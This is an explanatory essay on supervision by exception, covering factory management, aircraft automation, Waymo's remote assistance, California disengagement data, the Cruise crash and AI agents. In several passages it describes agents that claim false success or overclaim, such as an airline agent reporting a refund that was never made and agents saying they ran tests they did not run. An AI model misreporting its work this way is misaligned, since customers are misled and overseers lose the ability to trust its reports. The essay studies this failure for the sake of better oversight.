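# Vehicles that request help and AI agents that report false success

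## How supervision by exception works

In supervision by exception, the supervisor leaves routine matters alone and steps in only when something goes wrong. This allows one person to oversee many workers or machines, since nobody has to watch each of them continuously. The weakness is that a supervisor who is not watching must be alerted to problems, and often only the machine itself can report them.

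When road works block its lane, a robotaxi (a taxi with no driver aboard) may stop and send a question to a remote worker. The worker suggests a way round, and the car drives on. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) described such exchanges in a letter to US senator Edward Markey, and said that its staff do not watch the cars and give advice only when a car requests it.

An airline's customer-service agent, a program built on a language model, tells a customer that it has updated her reservation and sent a $686 refund to her card. The airline's database has no record of the refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives this as an example of a failure that spreads because nobody knows about it. No one at the airline has a reason to look into a case that appears closed, and the customer may well be the first to discover the error.

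### From the factory to the cockpit

Supervision by exception is older than computers. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor described it as the "exception principle" in *Shop Management* (1903), his treatise on running factories. Under this principle, a manager receives only condensed summaries, which always compare current results with earlier ones or with a standard. An assistant first goes through the summaries and marks whatever departs from the past averages or standards, including both especially good and especially bad results. Taylor contrasted this with a manager who wants to initial every report and believes that the mass of detail keeps him in touch with the business. He wrote that the exception principle gives the manager a full view of progress in a few minutes and leaves him time to consider policy and judge the important men under him.

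Taylor's summaries cover every element of the management, so a department that sends nothing leaves a gap that someone will notice. His assistant is also a different person from the foreman whose results are under review. A robotaxi or a software agent usually has to both carry out the work and decide whether anything about it should go to a human. Taylor knew that the quality of orders from above depends on the information from below. He wrote in the same book that his factory's planning room, which directed the men mainly in writing, needed "prompt and reliable written returns and reports" before it could order the next movement of each piece.

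Lester Bittel's *Management by exception* (1964) presented the principle as a way to systematise and simplify the manager's job. Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, complained that writers on management had said very little about what an exception is, and that nobody can manage by exception without a definition. Lewis proposed "a significant change with an identifiable cause". Requiring an identifiable cause is awkward for machines, since a supervisor would surely want to hear about a significant change whose cause nobody can identify.

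One practical answer is to fix thresholds in advance. *A Positive Theory of Accounting-Based Management by Exception* (2022) models budgeting this way. Early in the period, planners have time to think carefully about the processes they will later control, and they give the manager thresholds. The manager then has enough information to keep control without retrieving the details of the plan. However, a threshold covers only what the planners thought to measure, a limit that is tolerable in accounting but more serious on a public road.

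Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, brought the term *management by exception* into the study of automated aircraft with *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). It means that the machine acts on its own and the human steps in only after receiving a signal or noticing a problem. Under *management by consent*, the machine proposes an action and waits for a human to approve it. A flight computer working by exception would start descending at the point it had calculated unless the pilot intervened. A computer working by consent would display the planned descent and hold its altitude until the pilot pressed a button.

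A pilot in a cockpit can feel the aircraft tilt and read the instruments, so they will notice some problems without an alert. Someone overseeing a dozen machines from an office is far less likely to notice a problem unaided. The more machines one person supervises, the more they depend on alerts, and researchers have tested this dependence with drone operators.

Management by consent avoids part of this difficulty, because a human reviews every proposal, even when the machine has detected nothing wrong with it. But the human's workload then grows with the number of actions, which is the burden Taylor wanted to lift from his manager. Consent also doesn't confirm that an approved action succeeded. A human who approves a $686 refund has judged the proposal but still does not know whether the database recorded the payment.

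Real systems mix supervision by exception with supervision by consent. May Mobility (2026), which runs driverless shuttles, told Markey that its remote staff can suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes, when those choices may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. Staff therefore supervise the vehicle by exception for most of a trip and by consent at difficult moments, although its onboard software can still reject or delay what they have approved.

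### Recognising a problem and reporting it

A *request for help* is any signal by which a machine asks a human for information, a decision or a takeover. A request reaches the supervisor only if the machine recognises the problem and reports it. Here, "recognise" means that some part of the system registers the problem in a form that could affect what the system does next, which doesn't imply awareness. For example, a sensor check fails, a confidence score drops below a threshold, or a software tool returns an error and the agent's next message refers to it.

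Supervision by exception works as intended when a machine both recognises a problem and reports it. The robotaxi at the road works does this, as does a customer-service agent that cannot apply a discount, tells the customer so and transfers her to a human.

A machine may also recognise a problem and not report it. For example, an agent may record in its working notes that a booking tool returned an error, then tell the customer that everything is in order. Staying quiet is a failure if the problem persists, but a machine that solves the problem itself has no need to interrupt anyone.

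Sometimes the machine fails to detect the problem. A car's software may classify a flooded road as a wet one, or an agent may treat a tool's reply as confirmation of a payment that the tool did not make. A stricter reporting rule would not help, because the machine has nothing to report. These cases require better detection or a check by something other than the machine. If the machine did detect the problem, the information is already in the system and needs to reach the supervisor.

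A *silent failure* is a failure that the supervisor receives no signal about, whether or not the machine recognised it. Both cases look the same to the supervisor. Telling them apart requires a record of what the machine registered at the time, and even a good record may not settle the matter. A logged error that the software then ignored is fair evidence that the machine recognised the failure, but the absence of a logged error is weaker evidence that it did not.

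### The terms for vehicles

The standard vocabulary for driverless vehicles comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. It is published by SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for the vehicle industry. In *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), a spokesperson for the standard compared it to a constitution for the field's definitions.

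J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere a human could drive). The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for supervision. At both levels the system does all the driving within the conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain roads or weather. When a Level 3 system fails or the vehicle leaves those conditions, the system can issue a request to intervene, and a human who has stayed ready takes over. In the same situations, a Level 4 system must by itself reach a *minimal risk condition*, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot continue its trip.

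According to the notes on J3016 in Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, some Level 3 systems can reach a minimal risk condition unaided where there is a clear shoulder to stop on. They remain at Level 3 because they cannot guarantee this everywhere. If the human fails to take over, a Level 3 car may stop in its lane, which J3016 classes as a "failure mitigation strategy". A legal commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticised the term "minimal risk condition" as ambiguous. A supervisor who learns that a car has stopped cannot conclude from this that it has stopped somewhere safe.

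SAE International (2026) reworded its short descriptions of the levels in a September revision of J3016. Level 3 now involves human driving "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction", while at Level 4 human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk". Under the Level 3 wording, the human learns of trouble either from the machine, which must recognise and report it, or by noticing it without help. The wording does not cover a malfunction that produces no alert and is not evident. SAE cautions that the short descriptions are not the definitions, and that J3016 is not a safety standard. The levels describe the roles that designers intend for the system and the human, so a Level 4 car keeps that classification even if it drives into trouble without recognising it.

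*Remote assistance* is advice that a distant human gives to a driverless vehicle, which keeps driving itself. J3016 describes it as event-driven, meaning that something has to prompt it, and as a way to help the trip continue. In the vocabulary that the British standards body BSI (2023) adapted from J3016, remote assistance excludes the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention. Steering the vehicle from a distance is a separate category called remote driving. Senator Markey's office argued in its report on the companies' practices that remote assistance needs far more rigorous safeguards when nobody is behind the wheel than when the vehicle has a human backup, who can notice problems.

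There is less agreement on what should prompt a request. The best practice published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, treats circumstances beyond what the system can handle as "triggers" on which a vehicle can request assistance (AVSC, 2023). Waymo's cars also send requests in ambiguous situations that they could have handled alone. In either case, a careful design does not rely on an answer. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that if a request went unanswered, the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Aurora, 2026).

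A *disengagement* occurs when either the vehicle or a human switches off automated driving during a test. When the vehicle does so, the system has detected a problem and reported it. A test driver who takes over without a prompt may have caught something that the system missed, or may only have been cautious.

### The terms for AI agents

An *AI agent* is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling software tools, for instance to search a database, change a booking or run a program. Its *transcript*, which researchers often call a trajectory, is the full record of its messages, tool calls and their results.

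An agent has no obvious equivalent of a car stopped at the roadside. It ends its work with a closing message that reads much the same whether or not the task succeeded, so Advani compares the message with the state of the system. *False success* is an agent's claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it is not. An *honest failure* is a failed task that the agent reports as failed or hands to a human. Advani also counts a task as an honest failure if it is left unfinished with the agent asking for consent ("shall I proceed?"). Advani sets aside as ambiguous any closing messages that fit both descriptions or neither.

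An *overclaim* is a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. It is judged against the transcript, whereas false success is judged against the outcome. For example, an agent might write a correct program and say that it ran the tests when the transcript contains no test run. This is an overclaim but not a false success, because the program works, though the supervisor now trusts a check that never happened. An agent can also report false success without overclaiming, as when it does everything it reports but the task fails because one of its tools did not save the change.

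### Misses and false alarms

A *miss* is a problem that raises no signal. A *false alarm* is a signal raised when there is no problem. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 jobs, of which 50 involve a problem.

| | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| No problem | 95 (false alarms) | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of problems that raise no signal, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of jobs without a problem that raise one, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. The supervisor therefore receives 135 signals, of which 40, about three in ten, concern a real problem. If problems became rarer, at 10 in every 1,000 jobs, and both rates stayed the same, there would be 8 real signals and 99 false alarms, so roughly one signal in thirteen would be real. A more reliable machine can thus give its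 supervisor less reason to believe each signal, even though its detector is no worse.

The 10 misses can come from either step. If the machine recognised 44 of the 50 problems and reported 40 of those, the share of problems that raised a signal is the product of two fractions:

44/50 × 40/44 = 40/50 = 80%

In that case, the machine failed to recognise six of the ten missed problems and recognised the other four but did not report them. A machine that recognised only 40 problems and reported all of them would produce the same table, so an engineer cannot tell from these counts alone which step to repair.

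The counts also depend on what qualifies as a problem, a complaint Lewis made earlier in a different setting. If a robotaxi requests advice and then finds its own way before anyone answers, one observer might count the request as a false alarm and another as a sensible precaution. The "no signal" column also needs care for AI agents, because an agent that has failed often tells the supervisor that the job is done, which is worse than sending no message.

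Designers can usually trade false alarms for misses, or the reverse, by moving the threshold at which the machine sends a signal. False alarms are easier to notice because each one takes up some of the supervisor's time, so supervisors complain about them quickly. A miss takes none of the supervisor's time that day, so an operator who sets the threshold based on complaints will tend to set it too high. To count misses, someone must use evidence other than the machine's own report to check jobs that raised no signal.

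## Waymo robotaxis that ask remote staff for advice

After a robotaxi asks for help, the outcome depends on the person who answers and on how many other cars need an answer at once. Waymo described its process in a letter to Senator Markey dated 17 February 2026. That winter, a wrong answer in Austin and a power cut in San Francisco caused trouble even though the cars had asked for help.

### From question to answer

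Waymo's cars request advice in ambiguous situations. Waymo's public explainer *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where an unusual arrangement of traffic cones indicates that a lane closes or shifts. The car may send a question to confirm which lane the cones close.

Waymo's system sends the question to an available remote worker whom the company has trained and certified for that type of request. The simplest tasks include checking whether the car is empty or clean. Suggesting a path around an obstacle is among the most complex, and workers need separate certification for the tools involved. A senior group called the Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States, handles collisions, contact with the police and towing.

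The worker has to make sense of the scene from scratch. They can view live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D graphic of what the software has detected, and they can rewind the feeds to see what happened just before. Often they only need to answer the car's question. In harder cases they can indicate that a lane is closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path.

Waymo designed the car's software to refuse a suggested path that would be unsafe in the current conditions, and told Markey that it checks this in every software release. In one of the company's videos, a remote worker suggests a route that a cyclist is about to ride into, and the car waits instead of refusing the suggestion. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, the worker proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does.

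This safeguard works better for suggested paths than for answers to factual questions. The software can compare a suggested path with the objects its sensors detect, and not follow it if they conflict. It is less able to check an answer, because it will often have sent the question when its own reading of the scene was uncertain.

Waymo said that advice arrives, on average, within "a matter of seconds" of a request. The median one-way transmission delay is about 150 milliseconds for the company's US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, so most of the wait is the time the worker takes to read and reply. Meanwhile, the software stays in control of the car and keeps acting on what its sensors detect. The scene may change before the advice arrives, for instance if a van blocking the lane drives off. Waymo wrote that the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests before anyone has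 answered. The company leaves collision avoidance entirely to the software.

After giving advice, the worker returns to the pool, and their next request may come from a car in another city. Waymo contrasted this with the work of an aircraft dispatcher, who is responsible for a flight from start to finish. Short exchanges keep workers available but give them little chance to see whether their advice was right.

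### About 70 people for 3,000 cars

Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, according to both its letter and *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post published the same day. That is about 43 cars per worker, although some cars are presumably parked or charging at any moment. The 70 include the Event Response Team, who also have other duties. About half of the remote workers are in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest are in two cities in the Philippines. The fleet has since grown. In November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because some had entered closed freeway lanes.

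These figures come from Waymo, as does the claim that cars resolve most requests themselves. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the remote assistance programme in 2025 and spent several days at one of the centres. According to Waymo, the auditors confirmed that the programme follows the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice. They examined training, working practices and whether staff were advising the cars rather than driving them. Waymo did not tell Markey how often the answers are right.

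The company scores its workers on correctness and speed, and team leaders use a sample of cases to coach them. A worker who makes a mistake immediately loses their certification and has to retrain before returning, but this only applies to mistakes that somebody finds.

Waymo also told Markey that, over 127 million miles, its cars had been in 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. Remote staff take no part in avoiding collisions, so that figure is evidence about the driving software and provides little evidence about the quality of the staff's advice.

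Other companies give their remote staff somewhat different powers. Aurora lets them give only information and advice, and built its trucks so that nobody can drive them remotely. Tesla's staff can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it. They may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a much narrower tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, and said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

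Zoox, which also runs robotaxis, lets its remote staff see what the car's sensors detect and what the software intends to do next. The company monitors staff workload across its centres. If staff become too busy, it can bring in more people, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers. Motional's cars make more use of management by consent. When a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends a plan for a remote worker to approve or replace.

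### What the companies would not tell Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey's office put 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The question also covered the share of exchanges that changed a vehicle's plan. Waymo called this information a trade secret. May Mobility argued that companies do not measure it in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. Markey's office responded that the public needs the numbers to judge how autonomous the cars are.

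Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well its software performs, because the cars resolve most of them unaided. The raw count can mislead, since a company could lower it by making its cars less cautious without improving them. But Waymo's argument doesn't apply to other figures it could publish: how many requests its staff answer, how often an answer changes what the car does, and how long the slowest answers take. Those figures would help an outsider judge whether the staff can keep up. Waymo said only that requests per mile had fallen materially.

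Waymo's published figures are consistent with a wide range of request rates, so the staffing figures alone cannot show that requests are rare. Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, or roughly 400 miles a minute, and completed about 40 paid trips a minute. If each answer takes 30 seconds, which is an assumption and not a Waymo figure, the 70 workers could give at most 140 answers a minute. That is about one answer every three miles, or three or four per trip. The true rate may be a small fraction of this, since a company that staffs for busy periods will have idle workers at other times.

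Motional told Markey that about 90% of its remote exchanges in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share fell to about 6% after the company improved how its cars change lanes and steer around things. This is good evidence that engineers can remove a class of requests, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of requests rose or fell.

The inquiry got more information about transmission delays. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds each way. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from the car to the worker and 80 in the other direction, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. Markey's office warned that with slow connections, workers could give advice about a scene that had already changed. It cited research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. These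 delays probably matter less for advice than for remote driving, because the worker takes several seconds to reply and the car keeps checking its surroundings.

Markey had also asked about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had none, and Waymo declined to answer, citing confidentiality. Two weeks after Waymo's letter, federal investigators published details of a case in which a Waymo remote worker had given a car the wrong answer.

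### A school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the folding signs that tell other drivers to stop, were out. An empty Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction in daylight and clear weather. Texas law required the car to stop and stay stopped.

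*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes what followed. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles went past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus, and then a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

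The car had correctly stopped when other drivers had not, and had asked a remote worker a relevant question. The worker's answer led it to commit a traffic violation. Without an answer, the car might have stayed stopped until the bus left, although the software might also have driven on.

Nobody has publicly established why the worker answered "No". The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so it is unclear which part the worker meant. Markey's office suggested that the worker may have had no US driving licence or may have received outdated images. The first seems less likely because the worker was in Michigan, and Waymo's staff in the Philippines are the ones with Philippine licences. A short transmission delay is not a convincing explanation either, because the car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question, and the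 stop arms were still out when it drove off.

Markey's office also took the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. That doubt is fair for factual answers, because a car could confirm that nobody was in its path and still not know that the law required it to stay stopped. One possible remedy is to require a second worker's opinion when the first worker's answer would allow a car to stop yielding to what may be a school bus. The added seconds and the second worker's time seem justified when a child may be about to cross the road.

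As of September 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months. The board is examining the case together with similar ones in Austin, including an incident two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

#### The earlier passings

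Waymo's cars had been passing school buses in Austin since the autumn, and the company explained those cases differently in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September 2025 it widely deployed a software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After this, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the road.

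In those cases the software reached a wrong conclusion and acted on it. Waymo's explanation includes no request to remote staff. The passings were silent failures, so a faster or more accurate remote team could not have prevented them. The January case, however, began with a request that reached a human in good time.

In the first known case, on 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before a school bus had withdrawn its stop arm. Waymo's own monitoring found the incident. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, it decided to issue a formal recall. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, and it reported no collisions.

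Much of the evidence came from outside the company. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing them, and the school district reported the violations to the police. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cited 19 documented incidents by 24 November. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported 23 by late January, as well as nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, pointed out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because of its cameras, whereas in Atlanta someone has to witness a violation. If he is right, other cities without cameras may have had violations that nobody counted.

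NHTSA had reasoned similarly when it opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a single incident. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when pupils board and leave its buses, but Waymo refused, CBS News reported. A pause would not have depended on the cars recognising the fault. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and do so better than human drivers. He also noted that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. The 10,000 violations cannot settle the question because human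 drivers far outnumber robotaxis. A fair comparison would also need the number of stopped buses each group had met.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus incidents, The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency said that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo completed its software update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA intends to determine what caused the later incidents. Its findings may show how many followed a wrong answer from a remote worker, as on 12 January, and how many came from the software alone, which would require a different repair.

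### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Waymo (2026) described the incident in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services in the state.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go, and waits at the junction until somebody has dealt with the request. This qualifies what Waymo told Markey about its cars continuing to make their own decisions during a request, because the software remains in control but may keep the car stopped.

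For several hours this caused no notable trouble. Cars detected dark signals from about noon and kept carrying passengers. At about 3 PM, Waymo began bringing some cars back because its own facilities had also lost power. At around 5 PM, the number of confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers took longer to arrive. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its passenger service at about 5:55 PM and began parking cars or returning them to the depot more quickly. Service resumed the next day, except in places that were still without electricity.

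Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of 120 seconds or more in the affected area during those 11 hours. The commission's definition of such an event also requires that the vehicle could not proceed without outside help. Waymo argued that confirming this sometimes requires reviewing the stop by hand. The total may include cars stuck in heavy traffic, waiting to merge or standing behind another stationary vehicle, so it overstates the number of stops at dark signals, though the filing does not show by how much.

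More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Staff retrieved the vehicle by hand in the remaining cases, of which there were at most 63, and some of those vehicles were parked out of the flow of traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved. The commission had asked how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo gave no durations beyond the 120-second minimum, so the 96% could include cars that blocked a junction for forty minutes as well as cars that blocked one for two.

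#### How the queue grows

Waymo told Markey that it plans staffing based on the number of requests by city and time of day, along with projected trips and mileage. This works well as long as the cars run into trouble independently. In a blackout, hundreds of cars have the same difficulty at once, and one extra question per junction, which adds very little work on a normal day, can overwhelm the staff who answer.

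As a hypothetical example, suppose 70 workers take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can clear 140 a minute. On an ordinary evening, 600 cars each send a request every half hour. That makes 20 a minute, so most of the workers are idle. In a blackout, each car sends a request every three minutes. That makes 200 a minute, so the backlog grows by 60 a minute.

| Invented case, with 600 cars and 70 workers | Requests a minute | Answers possible a minute | Backlog |
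|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 20 | 140 | None |
| Blackout | 200 | 140 | Grows by 60 a minute |
| Blackout, with each answer taking 45 seconds | 200 | 93 | Grows by 107 a minute |
| Blackout, with half the requests removed | 100 | 140 | None |

The table doesn't account for the fact that a waiting car sends no new requests, so the backlog would grow more slowly as more cars got stuck. Suppose each car sends its next request three minutes after receiving its last answer. The backlog then levels off at 180 cars, because the other 420 send 140 requests a minute, exactly as many as the workers can answer. A car waits about 77 seconds for its answer, compared with 30 seconds when a worker is free at once. If each answer takes 45 seconds instead of 30, perhaps because the scenes are more confusing, the backlog levels off at 320 cars, more than half of the total, and the wait more than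 doubles to nearly three and a half minutes.

On the real evening, remote staff also had to help cars in other cities, and only some staff would have had the right certification. Waymo did not publish how many requests came in or how many people were on duty. The invented case still shows why staffing that is generous on average can fail within minutes.

#### Waymo's remedies

Waymo told the commission that an internal alert now goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so that staff can respond sooner. It said it can now also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests.

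The new alert addresses a gap in fleet supervision by using the number of requests as a signal. On 20 December, each car sent a request about its own junction, and each worker saw one request at a time, so workers had little reason to conclude that the service was running out of capacity. Somebody had to notice the pattern across all the requests, and almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of service.

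Marking an area replaces many small decisions by remote staff with one decision about a whole district. In the hypothetical case, the workers could keep up if the marking removed just over 30% of the requests. However, a wrongly marked district could affect every car that drives through it, whereas a worker's wrong answer to a single request affects only one car at one junction. Since the cars would still treat each dark signal as a four-way stop, the risk seems acceptable as long as someone removes the mark when the power returns.

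Both changes apply only to dark traffic lights. A flood or a large street event could lead hundreds of cars to send requests about something else, and neither change would necessarily help. Zoox makes fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are too busy, which is a more general measure because it responds to the workload whatever the cause. Waymo also took cars out of service in San Francisco, but by then some were already waiting at junctions. Withdrawing cars does little for those, which still need either an answer or a safe way to clear the junction without one.

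## Cars that did not recognise they were in trouble

A robotaxi that waits at a dark junction for remote staff has at least detected a problem. With nobody at the wheel, the company depends on the car to detect every problem that matters. Since 2014, California has collected evidence on this by requiring companies to report how often automated driving switches off during tests.

### Who switches off the automation

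Each company with a testing permit files a yearly disengagement report with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The California Code of Regulations requires companies to describe what caused each disengagement and name the party that initiated it, such as the automated system, the test driver or a remote operator.

Human drivers start most disengagements. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) examined the disengagement reports for 2022 and 2023 for the US Department of Transportation. On average, human drivers started 86% of the disengagements, so the vehicles started at most 14%. They also summarised an earlier study of 5,731 disengagements from 2014 to 2018, in which human drivers started 75%.

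The latest disengagement reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. The California DMV's announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), reports more than 9 million test miles but does not break down disengagements by whether the driver or the vehicle initiated them. It describes a disengagement as a safety driver taking control, which leaves out those initiated by the vehicle.

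The older figures suggest that drivers often act on trouble the car has not reported, but they do not measure how often the car misses a problem. Khan and colleagues noted that some drivers took over "out of an abundance of caution". A driver may also act a second before the car would have. Suppose the vehicle starts 14 out of 100 disengagements, all because of real problems. If half of the 86 human takeovers were merely cautious, the other 43 were responses to real problems, so the vehicle reported 14 of 57, or about 25%. If nine in ten were cautious, it reported 14 of about 23, or roughly 60%. Problems that neither the car nor the driver noticed never enter the reports, and counting them would lower both percentages.

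Engineers could narrow this range by replaying each takeover in simulation to see what the car would have done alone. Outsiders have little information, because companies gave distinct descriptions in only 4% of the 2022 and 2023 reports. Khan and colleagues sorted the known causes from these descriptions and attributed about 24% to wrong predictions of what other road users would do, 21% to planning, and 17% each to perception and system problems. The cause affects whether a car can report its own trouble, because a check can catch a broken sensor, but a wrong prediction may raise no error until the other driver does something else.

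#### Why the companies' figures differ

Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" because companies don't all report the same things. In the 2014–2018 data, two companies accounted for about 147,000 of the 159,840 disengagements, so an average of all the reports would mostly have reflected how those two kept records. The researchers removed the two companies' reports because they described every human takeover only as "operator takeover".

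Even one company's trend is hard to interpret. According to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, which used the DMV's data, Nuro averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. The drop could mean that Nuro's software got worse, that it moved its tests to harder streets, or that it told its drivers to take over sooner.

The reports also omit most commercial driving, because companies do not have to report disengagements when they operate under a deployment permit. Waymo's cars drove 32.3 million miles with passengers in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Companies drove nearly half of the 9 million test miles in the latest reports without a human operator in the car, so nobody on board could take over when the software missed a problem. The California DMV cautions that it did not design the reports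 for comparing companies.

#### The new rules

In February 2026, the California DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with other measures. It adopted new rules on 28 April and described them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Reporting now focuses on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, and companies must also report their mileage and more of their collisions. Some provisions took effect immediately, and the state is phasing in others.

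The February proposal defined a hard-braking event as one in which the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. It counted these events only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A company can count them from its logs whether or not the car recognised any trouble, so the measure depends less on a test driver's caution. However, none of the proposed measures records whether the car or a human noticed a problem first. If companies stop filing disengagement reports, the public will lose that imperfect information.

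### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A driverless car operated by Cruise, then the self-driving unit of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause, and published their findings in January 2024.

The crash began when a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. Exponent found that, up to that point, the car's software had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, Smart Cities Dive reported.

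The software detected a collision but misjudged it. Carrier Management (2024) reported Exponent's findings that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. The software classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

The wide-angle camera on the car's left side captured the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car finally stopped. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. The software also failed to identify that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, where a car has little reason to pull over. Exponent found no fault in the sensors or the car's maintenance.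 The car moved off at up to 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The car's software detected a crash and began a crash response, but it misidentified the kind of trouble the car was in. Pulling out of traffic is normally a reasonable way to reach a minimal risk condition, but it is dangerous with a person underneath the car. A check only for whether the software had detected a collision would have counted this case as a success.

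These findings do not show whether the car sent remote staff a request before it moved. A request would have protected the woman only if the car had also stayed still until somebody answered. Since the software had already classified the impact and chosen a manoeuvre, it may have had no question for remote staff. A safer rule would keep a car stationary after any collision near a person until a human had checked the cameras. A remote worker who looked at the left-hand camera might well have seen her legs. The rule would also make more cars block traffic after minor bumps, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is moving a car over somebody.

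#### What Cruise told regulators

In its early communication with some regulators, Cruise reported only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to documents that Bloomberg News reviewed and Fortune (2024) described. Cruise had a video showing that the car then dragged her. Its staff played the video, or tried to, in several meetings with officials but did not mention the dragging, and transmission problems kept some officials from seeing it. ITS International reported that Quinn Emanuel criticised this but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead (*Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*).

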